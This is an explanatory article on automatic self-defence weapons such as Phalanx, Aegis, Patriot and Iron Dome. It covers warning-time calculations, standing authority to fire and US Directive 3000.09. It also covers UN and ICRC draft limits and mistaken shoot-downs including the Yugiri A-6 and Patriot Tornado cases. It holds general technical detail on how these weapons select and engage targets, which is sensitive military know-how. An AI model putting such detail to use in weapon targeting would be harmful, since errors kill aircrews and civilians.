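# Automatic self-defence weapons: standing authority to fire, mistaken shoot-downs and the risk of escalation

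## What automatic self-defence is and why it exists

Automatic self-defence weapons are guns and missile batteries that can fire at an incoming attack without a person ordering each shot. Navies mount them on warships, and armies place them around bases, cities and troops in the field. A commander switches the weapon on and chooses the conditions for firing. Radar then detects objects in the air, a computer works out which ones meet the conditions, and the weapon aims and, if its setting allows, fires. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences and 63 had deployed more than one type.

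The technology dates from the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the Mark 56, which SIPRI counts as the first automatic air-defence system. The US military began to build automatic functions into its larger air defences soon afterwards. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington defence think tank, the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 prompted this change, and the threat of atomic air attack on the United States then sped it up. A pilot who means to crash into a ship does not turn away under fire, and even one bomber with an atomic weapon has to be stopped. Both threats called for a defence that could reliably hit fast targets in the short time before they arrived.

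### Four systems in service

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that defends the ship carrying it, at very short range, against anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got past every other defence. The current version can also fire at small boats, helicopters and drones. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire. Phalanx has been at sea since 1980 and can carry out the whole sequence by itself, from searching for a target to checking that it has been destroyed.

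Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a large radar, computers and several kinds of missile and gun to defend a ship and its group against aircraft, missiles, surface vessels and submarines. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Phalanx is part of Aegis, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office.

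Patriot is a mobile missile battery that guards places on land, and the US Army first fielded it in 1984. DOT&E describes Patriot's targets as both missiles and aircraft. Defending against both is awkward because an aircraft over the battlefield may well be friendly, while a ballistic missile falling towards a defended city almost never is.

Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets and artillery shells, in service since 2011. According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, each battery can cover up to 150 square kilometres. Its computer predicts where a rocket will land, and the battery saves its interceptors for those heading towards populated areas.

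### How much time there is

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The distance at which it appears, in kilometres, is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. Dividing this distance by the missile's speed gives the warning time.

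| Stretch of the missile's flight | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight (28 km) to impact | about 90 s | about 30 s |
| From first sight to eight miles (13 km) out | about 50 s | about 17 s |
| The last nautical mile (1.85 km) | about 6 s | about 2 s |

The slower column is the realistic one for recent attacks in the Red Sea. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, use cruise missiles that fly at around 1,100 km/h, or a little over 300 m/s (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*).

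The defence has to fit several steps into ninety seconds, besides a person looking at a screen and giving an order. The radar needs repeated returns before it can tell a missile from a wave, someone or something must identify the object, and an interceptor must fly out to meet it. If the first interceptor misses, the crew needs time for another. During fifteen seconds of hesitation, the slower missile comes 4.5 km closer and the faster one 13.5 km, about half the distance it had to cover. A taller mast helps only a little, since doubling the antenna's height to 40 m adds less than 8 km of warning. Machines are quick by comparison, and SIPRI reports that the British Rapier system needed six seconds from detection to launch.

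Defences on land also have little time to respond. People who live near the Gaza Strip may have only 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter once the sirens start, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*. The Conversation's *Israel's Iron Dome anti-missile system* puts the whole interception at two to three minutes, which cannot be right for the towns with the shortest warning. It also describes soldiers in the control centre assessing each rocket's path before a launch order goes out, so people still have a part in the process despite the short warning.

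Defending against ballistic missiles is harder. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the Patriot system, and argues that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. This judgement carries some weight because Hawley is not an enthusiast for automation.

Critics of military AI often also accept the argument about time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum period for human decision before a weapon fires, arguing that an operator with less than a few seconds can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. It exempts time-critical defensive systems. The exemption is hard to avoid, but it covers the weapons whose operators have the least time to decide.

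### Permission, limits and modes

If an attack would leave no time to ask for permission to fire, a commander has to give it in advance. This permission, called standing authority, applies whenever set conditions are met. Its envelope is the set of limits on which targets may be fired at, where, when, with which weapon and under whose supervision.

Automatic fire can be limited to a narrow set of targets. SIPRI reports that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic setting for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, though the system can engage many other kinds of target. The land version of Phalanx fires only at incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at attack boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

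A crew's authority to fire comes from its orders and is separate from the mode set on its weapon. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target and an operator must order the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley describes Patriot this way, and other writers call the two arrangements human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses the term "operator-supervised" for a weapon that selects and engages targets itself while a person can intervene. The directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" after its 2023 revision, as CNAS (2023) noted. A crew may hold standing authority to defend itself and still keep its weapon in semi-automatic mode. Once someone switches the weapon to automatic, it can fire under that authority without a further order from the operator.

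The machine acts on a track, the system's running record of one detected object: its position, speed, height and assigned identity. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a US Navy training text, describes a related shipboard system that builds tracks by combining data from several radars, IFF, and receivers that pick up an attacker's own radar signals. Depending on its mode, that system then either recommends engagement to the operator or fires the weapons and launches decoys itself. A track is an estimate, and the conditions for firing apply to that estimate, so a shot at an aircraft the system has misidentified can satisfy every condition.

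IFF stands for identification friend or foe. The defender sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically radios back the correct reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the aircraft may be an airliner without military codes or a friend whose transponder has failed. SIPRI notes that in practice these systems can positively identify only friends, and that close-in guns such as Phalanx rarely have them. Such guns select targets based on how an object moves.

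### Four possible outcomes

Whatever the mode, each track ends in one of four ways.

| | The object is an attacking threat | The object is not an attacking threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The defence fires** | Correct shot | Mistaken firing |
| **The defence holds fire** | Missed threat | Correct restraint |

A shot at a real threat that hits something else also counts as a mistaken firing.

Iron Dome's record shows why the table includes restraint. According to CSIS, armed groups launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells into Israel in the summer of 2014. The defence judged around 800 of them a threat to populated areas, fired at those, and shot down 735. Holding fire on the other 3,700 or so was correct restraint if the system predicted their landing points correctly, which cannot be determined from the totals alone. The roughly 65 failed interceptions were not missed threats, because the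 decision to fire was sound and the interceptor failed. A system's "success rate" usually describes how well its interceptors work and reveals little about how well it chooses targets.

Looser conditions for firing let fewer attacks through but put more innocent aircraft at risk, and tighter conditions do the reverse. Only better information reduces both errors at once. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) on Patriot in Iraq roughly estimate that a missile that gets through could kill thousands, and a shot at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. On those estimates, a commander should accept many mistaken firings to avoid one missed threat. The lower figure, however, fits a fighter with a crew of one or two. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* killed 290 people when it mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker, though it fired on its captain's order and not in automatic mode. Neither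 estimate accounts for how the other country may respond.

### USS Gravely, 30 January 2024

Even a correct shot can stop an attack only narrowly. At about 11:30 on the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the US destroyer *Gravely* shot it down. *Houthis fire anti-ship cruise missile toward Red Sea* (2024), the official statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, reported one missile and no injuries or damage. The Houthis said they had fired "several", according to Al-Monitor (2024).

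CENTCOM did not name the weapon that brought the missile down. The next day, four US officials told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the ship before a Phalanx gun stopped it (Liebermann and Bertrand, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). Destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and this was the first use of Phalanx in the campaign. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported that a senior defence official then confirmed the use of Phalanx but would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that the missile may have flown so low that the radar detected it late, or that the crew may have fired other weapons and missed.

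The only account of the last seconds is an outside estimate. Carl Schuster, another retired captain, says in Lendon's CNN article *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that the missile was probably flying at about 600 mph and was some four seconds from the ship when a burst of two to three seconds destroyed it. These figures are consistent, since a missile at that speed covers the last mile in six seconds, and a burst that began at a mile would end with three or four seconds left, after some 150 to 225 rounds. An operator who first had to notice the track, judge it and order the shot would have used up most of the margin. It is unclear whether an operator did so, because neither CENTCOM's statement nor the Military Times report gives the gun's mode that night.

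The missile was also about as clear a target as there is, flying fast and low towards a warship that the same enemy had been attacking for weeks. Even so, the gun left little margin for error. Schuster reckoned that large fragments of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 metres. About 2 per cent of the debris from a subsonic missile like this one might reach the ship, against up to 70 per cent from a supersonic or ballistic one. *Gravely* also faced at most a few missiles. Van Tol cautioned that the weapons the destroyers had met so far did not appear to be high-performance, and that it was not yet known how crews would handle coordinated salvos.

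### What this authority does not cover

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) defines autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets on their own. Taken literally, that covers a Phalanx in automatic mode. But Scharre, writing 36 years after the Phalanx went to sea, also says that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", so he plainly means weapons that operate without a person able to step in.

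The other big difference is whether the weapon searches for its target. A loitering munition, which SIPRI puts in a separate class from air defences, flies over an area until it finds something to attack. Its users must therefore describe in advance what a target looks like among everything else that may be there. A self-defence weapon stays beside the thing it protects and the target comes to it, so its users can describe targets largely by speed and direction.

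Errors by automatic self-defence weapons also tend to do less damage, though this distinction is less clear. Scharre assesses the damage a faulty system could do by the hazard of its task and the time that passes before a person can correct it. A Phalanx that began firing at the wrong targets would have about 20 seconds of ammunition and a crew on the same ship who could intervene. In Scharre's worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets over a wide area until it runs out of ammunition. A Patriot system falls between the two. It has a supervisor, but its interceptors can hit the wrong target many kilometres from the battery, and the supervisor needs time to notice the error.

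Automated nuclear retaliation also depends on a condition set beforehand, but it doesn't stop the attack. An interceptor, if it works, stops the incoming weapon, whereas a retaliatory missile hits the attacker's country and leaves the incoming warheads untouched. Firing it quickly therefore saves no cities, and firing it on a false alarm would destroy several. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) discusses the Soviet "Dead Hand", a Cold War system for making retaliation possible even if a first strike had killed the leadership. The remedies in that collection include binding agreements to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Applying such a rule to a ship's gun that has six seconds to fire would make the gun unusable.

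Defensive purpose, close supervision and a short list of targets do not rule out mistaken shoot-downs, however. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system mistook the jet for a missile attacking the battery. The crew had the authority to fire at such a missile, and Hawley notes that the shot was permissible self-defence under the rules of the time. When does standing authority stay within its limits, and what makes it fail?

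## Who may authorise a machine to fire in self-defence

The right to use force in self-defence belongs to states and to the people who act for them. A weapon in automatic mode fires under a permission that a government gave to its senior commanders, who passed it down to the captain of a ship or the officer in charge of a battery. Someone then put it into effect by changing a setting on the weapon. International law sets the outer limits of this permission. Rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how its members may use force, narrow it further. In the United States, a separate policy governs which weapons may select their own targets.

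### From the UN Charter to the ship's captain

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves every state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, adds two requirements that the article does not mention, necessity and proportionality. The International Court of Justice applied both in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Force is necessary if the state needed it to stop the attack, and proportionate if it was no more than that purpose required. Shooting down a missile in flight easily meets both requirements, since nothing milder would stop it. Bombing the launch site afterwards is harder to justify.

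Lawyers disagree about how large an attack must be before Article 51 applies. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. In 2003, in a case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, it left open whether mining a single warship could be enough. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Judge Bruno Simma, writing separately in the 2003 case, argued that a state may answer smaller attacks with limited defensive measures. The dispute matters mostly for what a state may do after the first exchange, since hardly anyone argues that one missile is too small an attack for a crew to defend its ship against.

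US forces apply these principles through the Standing Rules of Engagement, whose public portion dates from 2005. Under them a unit commander has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, so a commander may fire first. People at any level may judge that a threat exists, using all the facts they have at the time, and they should give a warning if time allows. A commander may also restrict when members of the unit fire in their own defence, and can likewise keep a gun out of automatic mode.

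In wartime a second basis for firing often applies. Once a senior authority declares an enemy force hostile, US units may attack it on identification alone, without waiting for a threat. The crew then has to work out whose aircraft it is, rather than what it is about to do. For each attack, the law of armed conflict also requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian objects, take precautions, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. Lawyers call this last rule proportionality too, although it is a different test from the one for self-defence by states.

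None of these rules requires a human decision before each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, US policy requires human judgement about how, when, where and why a weapon will be used, which is not the same as manual control. On that view, a captain who orders automatic mode has decided to use force against every object that meets the firing conditions until somebody changes the setting. A captain who knows the local air traffic can responsibly make that decision for the next hour, but making it for the next week is much harder because nobody on board knows what will fly past.

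### Whether a sensor can detect hostile intent

A missile on its way to a ship is already a use of force, so the crew faces a hostile act and need not guess at anyone's intentions. The machine has to identify the object and work out where it is going. Aircraft are harder to judge, because a pilot may approach a warship to attack it, to test its reactions, by mistake, or on a scheduled route to somewhere else.

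There is still a fair case for relying on sensors. The US rules allow fire on "demonstrated" hostile intent, and a pilot demonstrates intent through behaviour such as course, speed, a dive towards the ship, locking on with a targeting radar, or silence after repeated warnings. Sensors measure most of these, and an officer in a windowless control room has little else to go on. People also misread good data. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* believed the Iranian airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing.

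The case against rests on the same rules. They call for a decision based on all the known facts and circumstances, some of which never appear on a radar, such as an airline timetable, an intelligence warning or a ceasefire that began that morning. They also call for a warning when there is time, which is of little use unless someone can judge the response. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), places the obligations of the law of war on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". A person can therefore use a computer's classification as evidence, but not as a replacement for their own judgement.

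Defenders of automatic mode can accept all of this and reply that the commander did judge, in advance, that anything behaving in a certain way would be an attack. The question is then whether a judgement about a class of objects is good enough for each object in it. It very nearly is for fast, low objects heading straight for a warship, because almost nothing innocent behaves like that, but it is not for aircraft, because airliners and friendly aircraft belong to the same class as attackers. Aegis crews' practice of keeping the fully automatic setting for cruise missiles fits this distinction, and the legal case for standing authority is much weaker for other targets. The distinction does not help when the machine mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did with the Tornado.

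Waiting for certainty has also killed people. In May 1987 the US frigate *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. Washington then stressed to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting, and the following year *Vincennes* shot down the airliner.

The law is also unsettled about mistakes. The US rules judge commanders by what they knew at the time. The International Court of Justice applied a stricter test in the oil platforms case, where it called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and allowed no discretion. So a captain can obey every order while the state still breaks the law, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state. Automatic fire makes that excuse harder to argue, because perhaps nobody formed a belief about the aircraft. At most,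 the captain could plead a reasonable belief that the setting was safe.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A Patriot battery is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode it is operator-supervised, which the directive treats as a type of autonomous weapon.

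The boundary of the first of these classes is unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July 2026 that the directive does not make clear how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined. The directive's examples are modest, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. If an operator could designate a whole incoming raid as one group, the machine would choose the individual targets and their order while the weapon still counted as semi-autonomous.

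The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the directive, normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons used for local defence if they have human supervision, do not select people as targets, and are there to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for a person to handle one by one. The weapon must also protect either a staffed fixed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. The close-in gun on a crewed warship clearly fits. Patriot fits less clearly, because a battery may be protecting a city rather than a base, and the directive sets no distance limit for "local" defence.

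A weapon that skips the senior review still has to pass legal review, testing and the ordinary approvals for buying military equipment. It must finish an engagement within the time its commander intended or stop and ask an operator. The directive also requires the generals and admirals who run US operations in each region to get new approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it out of its category. For example, a base commander's request to let an anti-rocket gun fire by itself at people approaching the fence would have to go to the same three officials.

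The department revised the directive in January 2023, kept this structure, and changed several of its terms.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Local defence without senior review | Installations and platforms with people present | The same, plus deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels |
| Targets in that category | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment and other objects |
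| Limits on an engagement | Time the commander intended | Time and geographic area the commander intended |
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman |
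| Who may waive the senior review | Deputy secretary, for urgent need | Deputy secretary, for urgent need |
| Advisory body | None | A working group on autonomous weapons |

The geographic limit is an improvement for long-range interceptors. The new category for uncrewed vehicles loosens the policy and weakens the argument for having any exemption. In 2012 the exemption protected people who might die if a missile got through, and the supervisor was usually close to the weapon. If a missile hits an uncrewed boat, the operator loses equipment, but a mistaken firing to protect that boat may still kill an aircrew. The supervisor may also be far away, connected only by radio.

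### The update ordered in 2026

In mid-2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Its aim, as quoted by Just Security, was to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains". On 8 June, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported what appears to be the same order, which would put the deadline no later than 6 September. The update was still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. It is unclear whether officials missed the deadline or finished the work without announcing it.

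The directive's wording also matters for the department's agreements with AI companies. In February 2026 the department fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let its model Claude run fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) quotes the agreement's reported terms, which bar OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive, however, asks for human judgement but does not require manual control. If it is the relevant policy, the restriction may cover very little, and rewriting the directive could change what the restriction covers without any change to the contract.

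In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also issued corrected guidance to speed up the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Under the directive, a supervised gun that protects a staffed base from drones already skips the senior review, so the ordinary approvals are most of the scrutiny it gets.

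### What Congress requires

Congress has chosen to ask for information and has left the limits to the Pentagon. Its annual defence acts have added three duties, which the Congressional Research Service sets out:

- Since the act for fiscal 2024, the secretary of defence must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029.
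- The act for fiscal 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver under the directive.

The committees should therefore learn of a new directive within a month, whether or not the public does. The waiver rule has a gap for air defence. Weapons in the local-defence categories need no senior review, so there is no review to waive and Congress gets no notice. The yearly report may have the same gap if the Pentagon takes "lethal autonomous weapon" to exclude weapons with a supervisor. In March 2026 the research service still listed restrictions on the use of such weapons without human involvement as an open question for Congress.

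### How the UN drafts treat air defence

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The expert group responsible for the rolling text has held most of the discussions since 2017.

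The December 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It counts as autonomous even if a person sets the target parameters beforehand, and even if it only destroys objects. On a plain reading, this includes a ship's gun or a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The draft allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but does not name any. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the government of the Netherlands, the country that chaired the group, lists the inclusion or exclusion of existing defensive systems among the controversial points.

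If the definition does cover air defences, so does the draft's requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a transcript published by the United Nations, one delegation objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. This is a sound objection to a duty to approve each shot, but a weaker one to a duty to keep a working off switch. The December draft was closer to the latter, since it asked states to make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time.

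A later change, which added the words "with lethal force", may have been meant to narrow the definition. Israel, which operates Iron Dome, welcomed the change, according to another United Nations transcript. Under the new wording, an interceptor that hits only rockets might fall outside the rules, unless the clause about destroying objects covers it.

### The limits the Red Cross proposes

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that target people. It proposed to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use, and to require supervision by someone able to step in. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for a ban on weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, and would allow the others to attack only "military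 objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

| Limit | ICRC | UN draft, December 2025 | US directive, local defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Objects that are military by nature; never people | Military objects; limits on target types | Never people; since 2023, materiel only |
| Place | Limited area, for example one without civilians | A defined perimeter | Staffed bases and crewed platforms; since 2023, uncrewed vehicles too |
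| Duration and scale | Limits on both | Limits on duration and number of engagements | Time the commander intended |
| Supervision | Effective, with timely intervention and deactivation | Human judgement and control; timely deactivation | An operator who can monitor and stop the weapon |

The working paper uses the example of a civilian bus to explain the restriction to objects that are military by nature. An army may borrow the bus to carry soldiers, which temporarily makes it a lawful target, and then return it before the weapon strikes. A missile never becomes a civilian object, so this error cannot occur with a weapon that targets only missiles.

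Ship and land defences against missiles and shells easily pass this test, but automatic fire at small boats probably does not. A speedboat packed with explosives is military because of its use, and on radar it may look much like a fishing boat. Armed commercial drones raise the same problem. A navy that adopted the ICRC's rule might have to keep a person involved in decisions to fire at small boats and drones, even though these now approach in swarms.

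The rule governs the targets a commander may choose, and it does not protect an aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile. The limits on place and duration protect better against that error because they reduce the number of innocent aircraft that come within range. The UN draft's limit on the number of engagements would also help by stopping a faulty system early. But it would also stop one that is working properly, and in a saturation attack the defender might reach the limit with missiles still on the way.

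### The review conference of November 2026

By the summer of 2026 the ICRC considered the draft strong enough to negotiate from. In a working paper, it asked governments to keep the requirements that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and regretted that the restriction to objects that are military by nature had already been removed. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. The final report dropped the references to those four qualities, to design and development, and to ethical considerations. It kept a definition of the weapons, the requirement of human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

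Several governments made clear that they thought they had conceded little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and did not read it as requiring constant, direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told a preparatory meeting later that month that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. At the same meeting, Austria complained that important material had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought in changes at the last minute.

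The American position bears most directly on standing authority. Varella reports that in March the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A captain who checks the air traffic before switching on automatic mode meets that standard, whatever the weapon then does. If control were required, one could still ask whether anyone was able to stop the gun once it had picked the wrong target.

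The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without the mandate that most states wanted. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers the technology. The conference agreed to two more years of expert work to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).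 Until the experts finish, the general law of war and each government's own rules will set the limits on its ships' guns and missile batteries.

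## Close-in guns and interceptors that fire on a fixed rule

A captain's orders about when a ship's gun may fire automatically mostly become a few settings for the target's speed and direction. Iron Dome's rule is based on a rocket's predicted landing point instead. Both rules can be described in a few lines, and most of the accidents came from a failure at one identifiable step.

### How Phalanx deals with a target

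The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* divides the gun's automatic sequence into nine functions, from search to cease fire. They run roughly in this order:

1. A search radar measures the bearing, range, height, speed and heading of objects around the ship.
2. The computer discards any object that is moving away. It keeps one that is heading for the ship, or that could still turn and hit it, if its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can adjust both speeds within fixed bounds.
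3. The gun swings towards the object, and at about 8 km a second radar with a much narrower view begins to track it. A missile flying at 300 m/s is then about 27 seconds from the ship.
4. At about 2 km, when the computer calculates the best chance of a hit, the gun fires by itself in automatic mode. In manual mode, Phalanx's version of semi-automatic, it waits for the operator's order.
5. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim until the two meet.
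6. When the radar no longer shows an approaching threat, the gun stops firing.

If the first bullets miss, the gun has less than five seconds to make the correction in step 5. Bullets leave the barrel at about 1,100 m/s, so a bullet fired at a missile one nautical mile (1.85 km) away reaches it about 1.3 seconds later, ignoring air resistance. By then the missile is about 1,450 m from the ship, close to the gun's maximum effective range of just under 1,500 m.

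### What the rule leaves out

None of these steps establishes whose aircraft the radar is tracking, because Phalanx works without IFF. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* calls it a self-contained system that needs little wiring. A damaged ship can therefore still fire the gun as long as it has electricity and cooling water. But this independence also means the gun makes little use of what the crew know, for example that the jet overhead is their own.

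The current version, Block 1B, partly fixes this. Its infrared camera and control stations let operators see and identify a target before they fire, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX. The camera helps most against slow targets such as boats and helicopters. If a missile is 27 seconds away, an operator who takes the time to identify it may lose the chance to fire.

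The rule also takes no account of what lies behind the target. Bullets that miss can fly about 5.5 km, nearly four times the gun's effective range, and the computer does not check whether another ship is in the line of fire. The rule does not allow for wreckage either. In 1983 every step of the cycle worked when the frigate *Antrim* hit a target drone at close range during an exercise, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

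### Mistaken firings at sea

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the US frigate *Jarrett* was escorting the battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait when *Missouri* launched chaff, strips of radar-reflecting material used to decoy missiles. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit *Missouri*, two to three nautical miles away, without seriously injuring anyone. The drifting chaff should have failed the computer's test for minimum speed, and it is unclear why it passed.

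Accounts differ on why the chaff was fired. One places the gun's burst during a real attack that day, when Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the ships. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a false alarm later in the afternoon. The crew of the British destroyer *Exeter* had seen smoke on shore, where Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and warned the other ships of a likely missile. This version seems more plausible because it identifies the ships present and explains the mistaken warning. If it is right, someone's misreading of the smoke led to the chaff, which set off the gun.

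The same guns had not fired during the real attack. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, decoys confused the missile, which passed close behind *Missouri* before the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot it down. The War Zone reports that *Missouri*'s crew had switched its four Phalanxes to automatic, but they did not fire, and that *Jarrett* was out of range. Not firing at a missile that was going to miss may have been correct under the rule. But a Phalanx tests only for threats to the ship that carries it, so the same rule could leave a nearby ship unprotected.

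On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 attack jet west of Hawaii, this time because the ship's gun tracked the wrong object. The jet was towing a target for gunnery practice at 700 feet and 340 knots (175 m/s). The target was 2 m long and 18 cm across, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which also gives the jet's height and speed. The gun locked on to the jet instead, or possibly followed the cable up to it from the target. An A-6 coming in low would probably have met every condition in the rule, and it is much larger than the target. Both crew members ejected, and *Yugiri* rescued them.

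A mechanical problem was suspected at first, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, the Japanese Defence Agency's inquiry blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire while the jet was still within its range, and the gun selected the jet as its target and shot it down.

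How much time the officer had depends on the length of the cable, on which sources differ widely. The Aviation Safety Network puts the target 5.5 to 6 km behind the jet, so it would have arrived more than 30 seconds later. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* cites one official figure of 2.5 miles, or about 23 seconds, and a Japanese official who told Reuters that the cable was only 100 m long. At 100 m the gap would have been about half a second, too short for any officer to wait for the jet to get clear, so the inquiry's finding makes sense only if the cable was long.

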